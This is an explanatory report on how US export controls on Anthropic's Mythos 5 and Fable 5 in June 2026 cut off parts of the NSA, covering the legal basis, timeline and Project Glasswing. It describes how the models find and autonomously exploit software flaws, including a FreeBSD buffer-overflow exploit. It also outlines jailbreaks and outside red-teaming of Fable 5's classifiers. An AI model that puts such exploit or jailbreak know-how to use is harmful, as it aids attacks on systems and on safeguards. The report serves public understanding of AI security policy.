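# How US limits on Claude Mythos 5 cut off parts of the National Security Agency in June 2026

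## What happened, and what are Mythos 5 and Project Glasswing?

In June 2026 parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American spy agency, lost access to Mythos 5, an artificial intelligence model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and using them to break in. The model is made by Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot Claude. Earlier that month the Trump administration had put export controls on the model, limiting foreigners' access to it. David DiMolfetta (2026) reported the NSA's loss on June 23 in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, for Nextgov/FCW, a news site about government technology. A sister site, Defense One, ran the story the next day as *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. Its sources are two anonymous people familiar with the matter. One said that some NSA analysts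 had heard on Friday, June 19 that they would lose the model.

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It collects foreign intelligence by intercepting communications and other signals, and it also protects the government's secrets. According to *Mission & Combat Support*, a page on the NSA's website, the agency's staff keep military communications secure and produce the codes that protect American weapons systems. The NSA says it also defends its own networks and "national security systems", broadly the government networks that carry classified or military information. Software flaws matter to all of this work because intelligence collectors can get into a foreign computer through a flaw its owner has missed, and those who guard American networks need to find and fix such flaws before attackers do.

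### Mythos Preview, and why Anthropic held it back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that Anthropic had not specifically trained to hack. In the technical account *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attributed its hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work alone.

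They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model then read the code, ran the program and tested possible flaws. Within weeks they had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash a machine remotely.

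A flaw of this kind is called a vulnerability. An exploit is a working way to use it, and building one can be hard. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old vulnerability in FreeBSD, another operating system, which many servers run, and built an exploit for it with no human help after the initial prompt. When a computer tried to identify itself to a FreeBSD file server, the server copied part of the message into a 96-byte space in memory, but the only length check allowed up to 400 bytes. The excess spilled into neighbouring memory. The exploit sent six requests, one after another, that used this spill to add an attacker's key to the list of keys the server accepts. A stranger anywhere on the internet could then take complete control of the server.

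Many vulnerabilities never lead to a working break-in. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. A specially made video file could trigger the flaw and crash the program, but Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be difficult to turn into a working break-in.

Anthropic was most worried about Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. When the company's researchers had Opus 4.6 try to turn a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for a way into a system before going home and had one the next morning. *Measuring LLMs’ ability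 to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) named this ability as one of the main reasons for the limited release. An outside evaluation, quoted by the technology and security site OODA Loop, also found a step up over earlier models. When the evaluators gave Mythos Preview network access and told it to attack, it carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that would take human professionals days.

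The case for holding the model back was that the people who maintain important software should get it first and fix what they can before others have something similar. Carlini and colleagues expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier bug-finding tools had done. In the short run, attackers could have the advantage, particularly if AI companies released models carelessly. In Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, an administration official accused the company of "fear tactics" and of using the model to win friends in government, but agreed that the government had a duty to evaluate it.

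### Project Glasswing

Anthropic organised this head start as Project Glasswing. Members received Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source software that others rely on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name, and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

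The programme grew quickly, and published counts of its members differ. In April, Axios reported around 40 organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated June 2, put the first group at roughly 50 and announced about 150 more in over 15 countries. Defense One later gave the total as roughly 150, apparently counting only the new organisations. Anthropic's figures add up to about 200, though each new organisation still had to meet the company's security requirements before it got the model.

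The new members added industries that the first group mostly lacked, such as power, water and healthcare. 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, listed Samsung and NATO among the new members. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and fixing them.

The NSA was in the first group, though Anthropic did not announce it. Axios' *Scoop*, published on April 19, cited two sources who said the agency was using Mythos Preview, one of whom said it was among the organisations Anthropic had not named. It was not yet clear how the agency was using the model. In early June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a claim that the work included attacks on others' systems and that about half a dozen Anthropic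 engineers were working inside the agency.

Reports give better detail on a defensive use, by the agency's red teams. A red team attacks its own organisation with permission. The official US definition, in NIST's *red team* glossary entry, is a group that emulates an adversary to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. According to Defense One, a US official told The Economist's defence editor that NSA red teams had tested internal networks with Mythos, and that their authority to use it came through Glasswing. Those teams' access therefore depended on membership of a private company's programme.

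### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it could prevent their misuse. On June 2 it wrote that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it judged its safeguards ready and launched Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, both on June 9.

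Both products run on the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported, so the difference between them is in the safeguards. With Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival one. When a classifier detects either, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice of the switch. Anthropic made the classifiers deliberately cautious, so they also catch harmless requests, but more than 95% of early sessions involved no switch.

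Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5. It offered the model as an upgrade to everyone who already had Mythos Preview, at less than half the price, and planned to add more users in consultation with the US government. Anthropic told users to expect Mythos 5 to be comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so an organisation that lost Mythos 5 but kept the earlier model would have given up only a modest amount of ability.

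A jailbreak is a technique for getting round safeguards like those on Fable 5, usually an oddly worded prompt that leads the system to produce what it should have blocked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which open up a whole class of harmful behaviour. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks. More than 1,000 hours of testing turned up none, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to make any model immune. Users of Mythos 5 did not need a jailbreak for security work, because Anthropic had already removed the relevant blocks for them.

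Anthropic released successors to both models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The current public version is Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

### Dates, February to July 2026

The US government took two separate actions against Anthropic in these months, and they are easy to confuse. In one, a dispute over military use of Claude led the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which is a finding that its products endanger defence systems. PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) covered the announcement, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) covered the formal notice a week later.

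On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 unless the government granted a licence. A US official confirmed that the order came from the department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). That evening, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was switching off both models for all customers. DiMolfetta attributed the NSA's loss of access to this order, although the headline on the Nextgov/FCW version of the story points to the supply-chain dispute.

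Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the order in stages. The Washington Examiner obtained the letter that let selected organisations regain access (*US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, 2026), and Chatham House discussed the full reversal that followed within days (*The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
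|---|---|---|
| February 27 | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announces the supply-chain-risk designation | PBS NewsHour |
| March 5 | The Pentagon formally notifies Anthropic of the designation | Michigan Public |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing | Anthropic |
| April 19 | News breaks that the NSA is using Mythos Preview | Axios |
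| June 2 | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations for Glasswing | Anthropic |
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Mythos 5 for vetted users and Fable 5 for the public | Anthropic |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department issues its order; Anthropic switches off both models for all customers | Anthropic |
| June 19 | Some NSA analysts learn that they will lose Mythos | Defense One |
| June 26 | The Commerce Department lets more than 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Washington Examiner |
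| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models | Chatham House |
| July 1 | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide | Anthropic |

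## What did the order of June 12 limit, and why did it shut out Americans too?

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Until further notice, the company needed a government licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any country or release them to foreigners, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not forbid to use them.

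The government did not publish the letter, but journalists obtained it. Reuters saw a copy on Monday, June 15, and Dawn carried its story as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter a day later, according to the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The order's wording is therefore better documented than much else in this affair, which rests on accounts from unnamed officials.

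The order came from the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports and administers the rules that Lutnick relied on. Some headlines attribute the controls to the White House, including Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* and Defense One's story about the NSA. The White House did take part in what followed. A source told Reuters that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, joined a meeting with Anthropic at the Commerce Department on June 15.

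### What the letter required

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without the public comment period that usually comes before a new regulation. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters concerned dealings with specific buyers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) described the Anthropic letter as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

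Lutnick's letter covered several kinds of transaction, which HEAL Security, a cybersecurity site, matched to definitions in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules that BIS enforces. An export means sending or taking the model out of the United States. A reexport means sending it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer means handing it over within a single foreign country. The definition of an in-country transfer does not cover one American company passing the model to another, although Axios, in the first report on the letter, called these transfers "domestic", which could suggest that such a handover needed a licence.

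The letter also covered deemed exports, in which a company releases controlled technology to a "foreign person" inside the United States. The term covers organisations incorporated abroad and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A French engineer working in California on a temporary visa would count, but one with a green card would not. Anthropic used the looser phrase "any foreign national" in its public statement.

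Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, Reuters reported. He named two models that required a licence, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg, quotes a sentence of the letter that refers more loosely to "the Mythos or Fable models". A cautious reader might have thought this included the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not read it that way, and announced that access to all its other models would continue.

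### From a limit on foreigners to a shutdown for everyone

A company can often comply with an export control by not shipping the product abroad, but that was not enough here because of the deemed-export rule. Under section 734.13(b) of the EAR, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under this rule, an Ohio manufacturer that shows restricted blueprints to a visiting Brazilian engineer has exported them to Brazil.

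Anthropic also had to keep the models from foreign nationals inside the United States, many of whom worked for its American customers, so blocking connections from other countries would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* pointed out that these people did not need an Anthropic login. Customers had connected the models to internal tools, coding software and automated agents that send requests on their own, and a foreign employee or contractor could reach the model through any of them. Anthropic would then receive a request from an American company's system without knowing who was behind it.

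The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein observed that this could shut out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Anthropic also had very little time to comply. It received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. Its statement that evening gave no deadline, but the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time allowed at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic said it was not technically feasible to block only foreign users at such short notice, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's statement announcing the shutdown made no exception for American government users.

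Lutnick's directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* called the shutdown voluntary "in a manner of speaking", since Anthropic acted under threat of penalties. Any mistake in sorting users could have been a violation, and Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

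Anthropic probably had to cut off Americans' access to Mythos 5 too because it could not tell which users were foreign. It knew which organisations had the model, but an American power company, for example, may have foreign employees. Lutnick's later letter, which restored access for selected organisations, supports this explanation because it expressly exempted their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own, from the licence requirement.

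### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR concerns the military-intelligence services of certain countries. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used its power over emerging technologies in this way.

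Section 4817, the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, requires officials to identify a technology before the Commerce Department can control it. The President is in charge of a regular identification process, which includes the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments and must have a notice and comment period, as the copy of the statute on the legal site LegalFix shows. The Commerce Secretary then sets controls on the technologies "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", meaning through this process. The statute gives "informing a person that a license is required for export" as an example of an interim control. This almost exactly describes an is-informed letter, so the statute clearly supported Lutnick's choice of that form.

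If nobody had put Mythos 5, or AI models like it, through the identification process, it is hard to see what gave the department the power to control them under this section. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). He compared is-informed letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy Departments help to review. His answer may accurately describe how BIS normally handles such letters, but it does not explain how the models became an identified technology.

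Section 744.22(b) requires no such process. It allows BIS to notify an individual company that it needs a licence because there is "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" a military-intelligence purpose in certain countries. The text on the BIS website lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus the countries in two other groups. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

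Mayer Brown's lawyers thought that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear a factual basis. But they found no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide licence requirement that covered every foreign person, whatever the purpose. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to serve a hospital in Canada, although Canada is not on the list. The department could reply that "diversion" includes indirect routes, since a Russian agency could work through a customer in a friendly country. That possibility is a stronger reason to check customers in friendly countries than to require a licence for all of them.

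### Is remote use of a model an export?

Both provisions apply only if something leaves the company's possession. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, stay on the servers that run it. A user sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer but not a copy of the model. BIS had considered similar arrangements in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering companies' questions about how the rules apply to them.

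In the earliest advice, BIS (2009) found that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". It added that such a provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality, the information that Anthropic lacked on June 12. American cloud companies had by then had this official advice for 17 years.

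In the 2011 opinion, BIS decided that foreign employees' access to a cloud provider's servers for maintenance was not a deemed export of the data that customers stored there. But it warned that a foreign employee's access to other controlled software or technology could still require a licence, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. For AI companies, that warning matters most for employees who handle the model weights.

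The closest match is BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which dealt with customers who use a program on the provider's servers without downloading it. BIS concluded that this is not an export of software, even when the user is a foreign government. All three opinions were still in *Advisory Opinions* on BIS's website a month before Lutnick's letter.

BIS regulations support the same conclusion. A deemed export requires a "release", and when BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that potential access to a technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which the computer runs. Giving a foreigner in the United States source code can be a deemed export, but giving them object code is not,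 even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. A person who only sends prompts to Fable 5 sees neither kind of code.

Members of Congress have also acted as though BIS lacked this power. On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as exports, reexports and transfers. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* adds a definition of "remote access", which the 2018 statute lacks. The bill was aimed mainly at foreign companies that rent advanced AI chips in data centres when they cannot legally buy them. It was not law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and a lobbying group was still urging its passage on June 25 in FDD Action's *H.R.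 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Mayer Brown's lawyers took the bill as a sign that BIS needs additional authority to regulate remote access. The bill is some evidence that BIS lacked the power, though lawmakers sometimes write a power into law only to remove doubt about it.

### The case for the department

The government's position is stronger than these objections suggest. Rozenshtein, who called the Pentagon's separate case against Anthropic legally dubious, thought the export order had "at least a facially plausible legal framework". He treated control of the weights, control of the model's answers and control of any access to the model as separate questions.

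A control on the weights is the easiest to defend, because the weights are the technology itself and giving them to a foreign employee looks like an ordinary deemed export. But a control on weights alone would have affected some of Anthropic's staff and almost no customers.

The department's best argument for going further is that Mythos 5's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The EAR's definition of "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and Rozenshtein gave equipment and software for cyberattacks as examples of those items. A working exploit that Mythos 5 writes for someone in another country may fit that definition, and the user has plainly received it. The 2014 opinion allows for this, since BIS found no export of software but wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context". BIS also limited the 2009 opinion to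 the facts the company had described, in which customers ran programs on rented machines, whereas someone who asks Mythos 5 for an exploit is getting the provider's product to do the work.

This argument does not fit the letter very well. Lutnick put the licence requirement on the models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items that those answers might help to develop. Most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks, so a ban on all foreign access can only be justified as a precaution, which assumes that the company's safeguards cannot separate dangerous requests from the rest. Rozenshtein noted that the two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards could do this. The precaution is easier to defend for Mythos 5, which lacked Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, although Anthropic had vetted its users.

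The department could also point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this to its models. If enough answers amount to a copy of the model's abilities, giving someone access to the model starts to resemble transferring it. The Harvard Law Review essay found this argument unconvincing because handing over object code is not a deemed export, even though the recipient could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

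The order also has a practical defence, set out in Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On this view, export controls have always covered intangible technology, and officials who believe foreigners can unlock dangerous abilities should stop the release first and argue about the technical details later. The department had no narrower rule ready. The Biden administration had written one that would have put model weights on the control list, but Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. Courts also tend to give the government leeway on national security, as Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautioned readers who expected Anthropic to win easily.

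On balance, the order was strongest against foreign employees with access to the weights and weakest against ordinary foreign users of Fable 5. It did not target Americans at home, including those at government agencies.

### Questions from Congress and a customer's lawsuit

House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin wrote to Lutnick on June 18. In their letter, Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked twelve questions and requested a reply by June 26. Several questions address the weak points in the legal case. The members asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public-notice process for emerging technologies, and what facts supported its finding of a military-intelligence risk. They asked whether other public models had the same abilities and whether the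 department had tested them to the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get a licence or have the requirement withdrawn, and who in the administration would decide.

The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*. Kessler answered some of the same questions at the July hearing. He told the committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of the model spreading, and that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for such assessments. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules for all of them.

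Legion LegalTech, an American start-up and Anthropic customer, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that it wanted a judge to throw out the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it. Legion had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), and said each day without the model was disrupting its business.

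Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, because using a model over the internet does not release its technology. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the President's emergency economic powers. The second argument may have been irrelevant, since Lutnick had not cited those powers.

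The case, *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, could have tested whether remote use of a model counts as an export. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, a week after Legion sued, so an injunction would have had little left to block. News coverage has reported no ruling in the case.

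## Which parts of the NSA lost access, and what did they keep?

Some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos, as did the red teams that test the agency's own networks. The agency may have kept an earlier version of the model. All of this comes from anonymous sources. No public account names the offices affected, gives the number of people who lost access or identifies the networks on which they used Mythos.

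### Three accounts of the loss

Defense One gave the most detail, citing two anonymous sources. One said that some analysts had heard on "Friday" that they would lose access. The other said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions of the technology under prior arrangements. Each claim comes from a single source. The Friday was probably June 19, because GovCon Wire dates the original Nextgov/FCW report to the following Tuesday, June 23.

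The red teams could no longer use Mythos because their authority to use it had come through Project Glasswing, according to a US official. Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, passed on the official's explanation, and Defense One summarised it. The official's main point was that a senator had misunderstood what he was told about the NSA's tests with Mythos. Joshi had quoted the senator's remark about the tests, and social media users turned the quotation into a claim that the model had hacked the agency. Joshi posted a clarification on X on June 21, according to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

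Defense One wrote that "parts" of the NSA had lost the model, while the New York Times headline of June 23 refers to the whole agency. The narrower version is safer because Defense One's source spoke of only some analysts, and headlines tend to drop such limits. The Times report cited US officials, and its headline also appears in PULSE's *N.S.A. Lost Access to Powerful A.I. Model Amid Anthropic Dispute* (2026), an aggregator's page on the coverage. Reuters mentioned the Times report the same day, in a story that The Standard ran as *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports*.

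The three accounts may not be independent. The Times report came after Joshi's post, Defense One cited both, and the same officials could have spoken to more than one journalist. The analysts and the red teams could also be the same people, since someone who looks for software flaws might well be called an analyst. If they were separate groups, staff outside security testing also lost access, and nobody has described their work.

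The claim that the NSA got Mythos through Glasswing has better support. In April, two months before anyone lost access, one of Axios' sources said the agency was among the organisations Anthropic had not named. The Next Web and Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* also linked the NSA's use of the model to Glasswing, but both reports appeared after Joshi's post and may have repeated it.

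### Export controls or the supply-chain dispute?

The Nextgov/FCW story, as Defense One carried it, attributes the loss of access to the export controls, but Nextgov/FCW's own headline included the words "amid Anthropic supply chain dispute". The site was still linking to the story under that headline on July 1, when *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the controls were ending.

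The confusion is understandable because the government had acted against Anthropic twice, for nearly opposite reasons. As Axios described it, the Pentagon blacklisted the company as too dangerous for the government's own use, while the Commerce Department treated its models as too dangerous for foreigners. The blacklist sounds much more likely to take a tool away from an American spy agency.

The timing suggests that the export controls caused the loss of access, rather than the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon made that designation formal in March, and the NSA was using Mythos Preview in April. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that by late May the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had authorised the agency to keep using an Anthropic model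 despite the designation. Analysts told Breaking Defense (2026) that the Pentagon had been banning most Anthropic products while making an exception for Mythos. The designation had been in force for three months without ending the NSA's access, while the reports of a loss came within two weeks of the June 12 order.

The supply-chain dispute may still have made the NSA easier to cut off. Small Wars Journal described the designation as carrying an implicit ban on federal purchases, and in late May Anthropic and the government were still finalising a classified contract for the agency. With an ordinary contract, the NSA would not have had to rely on a company's early-access programme for its red teams. This is an inference, as no official has publicly made the connection.

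### Why did cleared Americans lose the model?

Anthropic shut out everyone because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. But the NSA requires its employees to be US citizens, so Lutnick's letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve them, and the agency could have confirmed its employees' citizenship more easily than most customers.

No report explains why the NSA did not get an exception. The most likely reason is that it received Mythos 5 the same way other Glasswing members did, and so lost it when they did. In its launch announcement, Anthropic restricted the model's cybersecurity version to Glasswing partners. Anthropic said it was working with the US government on the release but did not mention a separate government service.

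An exception would also have taken time to arrange, because Anthropic would have needed an assurance that no foreign person could reach the model through the agency or its contractors. The NSA might have had to check before giving that assurance, since it works closely with the intelligence services of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes alliance. No report suggests that foreign colleagues were an obstacle. But with so little time and the threat of penalties, a shutdown without exceptions was the safest course for Anthropic.

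The government's later actions suggest that it did not mean to cut off its own agencies. When Lutnick first loosened the order on June 26, he let government agencies as well as companies use Mythos 5 again, according to the Washington Examiner.

### Why did the analysts hear a week later?

Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 on June 12, but the analysts did not get notice until June 19. Defense One's source said they had learned that they *would* lose access, which, taken literally, means they still had the model a week after every other customer had lost it. Defense One did not report who sent the notice, so any explanation of the delay is an inference. A notice from Anthropic would suggest a delayed shutdown, while one from the analysts' own managers could reflect a decision inside the agency.

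The simplest explanation is that the notice came after the cutoff. The analysts may have lost Mythos 5 on June 12 like everyone else, and a manager may have confirmed it the following week. The future tense would then be loose wording by the source or the reporter.

It is also possible that the analysts were using a copy that Anthropic could not switch off remotely. The intelligence agencies' classified networks never connect to the public internet, and the agencies run their AI models mainly on a separate Amazon cloud, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A model installed there would keep working after the commercial service stopped, until someone removed it or told staff not to use it. That decision could easily take a week. Staff on the agency's unclassified networks, which rely on ordinary commercial data centres, would have lost the model at once.

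This explanation is harder to accept because Mythos 5 had been out for only three days when the order arrived, which is very little time to install a new model on a classified network unless the NSA had received it before the launch. Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, so some officials had early access to the underlying model. Nothing public shows that the NSA's analysts were among them.

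The analysts may instead have been using the older Mythos Preview, which the agency then withdrew as a precaution. The government's lawyers could have spent the week working out how far the order reached, especially because one sentence in Lutnick's letter was loosely worded. This explanation would account for the delay and the future tense, but it conflicts with Defense One's report that the analysts lost Mythos 5.

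A late notice requires the fewest assumptions, but it is also the explanation that fits the source's words least well.

### Why did the red teams lose "Mythos"?

Joshi's official said the red teams had lost "Mythos", yet the order did not name Mythos Preview. Senator Mark Warner described the teams' tests at a hearing on June 11, according to Straight Arrow News. Mythos 5 had come out only two days earlier, so the teams had probably done most of their testing with Mythos Preview, the older model. It is not obvious why they could not return to it.

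The official's explanation was that their authority came through Glasswing, but some Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview. Several companies told Bloomberg that they still had a version older than Mythos 5, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. The network equipment maker Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed this on the record. Others lost access after the order, including the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and Straight Arrow News reported that Britain's AI Security Institute could no longer use Mythos either.

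Cisco and Dragos are American, and International Business Times UK also wrote that the partners who kept the preview version were "domestic". So Anthropic may have treated American members more generously than foreign ones, although it declined to comment to Bloomberg and has not published a list. If American members were favored, the NSA should have kept the preview version too, and membership of Glasswing does not by itself explain why the red teams would lose it.

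The official may have said "Mythos" and meant Mythos 5. In that case, the red teams could have upgraded on June 9, lost Mythos 5 on June 12, and then gone back to Mythos Preview, or at least been allowed to. People used the name loosely throughout the affair. Defense One's story, for example, has "Mythos 5" in the headline but only "Mythos" in the sentence about the analysts. This reading also fits with the second anonymous source, who thought earlier versions might still be available.

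The word "authority" could also mean that the NSA told its testers to stop while Mythos Preview was still working. A red team needs permission to do things that would otherwise be serious offences, so its permissions matter as much as its software's capabilities. If the NSA had approved the use of Mythos on the understanding that Glasswing covered it, the June order could have put that approval in doubt. But the official's wording reached Defense One through Joshi, and it may not be exact enough to support this reading. Loose use of the name "Mythos" is the more likely explanation, though neither explanation has been confirmed.

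### What could the agency still use?

"Earlier versions of the technology" probably means Mythos Preview, but it could also include older Claude models such as Opus. The order covered neither. Anthropic's Firefox experiment showed that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus at security work, so a red team that went back to Opus would have lost most of what made Mythos useful, while one that went back to Mythos Preview would have lost little.

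The phrase "prior arrangements" is also open to interpretation. Glasswing was one such arrangement, since it first gave the NSA Mythos Preview. Another was Wiles's authorisation, which covered "an advanced model made by Anthropic", though the officials who described the authorisation did not name the model. The classified contract could have become a further basis for access, but the May report described it as unfinished, and no later account says it had been signed by June.

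If different teams relied on different arrangements, some could have lost Mythos while others kept it. That would explain why Defense One wrote of "parts" of the agency and why its second source was unsure what remained. Anthropic's data retention rule also suggests that the NSA had its own terms for classified work. When Mythos 5 launched, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, even when they used the models through another company's cloud. A spy agency could hardly let a private company store its classified questions. Whether the NSA had an exemption is not public.

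At Anthropic's standard rates, staff who went back to Mythos Preview would have been using a more expensive model. The company charges by the token, a chunk of text often shorter than a word. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced, compared with $10 and $50 for Mythos 5. No report gives the price the NSA paid.

The older model, Mythos Preview, would also have had no upgrade available while the controls lasted, because the order blocked its update, Mythos 5. Even minor updates are harder on an isolated network. Anthropic cannot send them over the internet, so someone has to bring each new version in.

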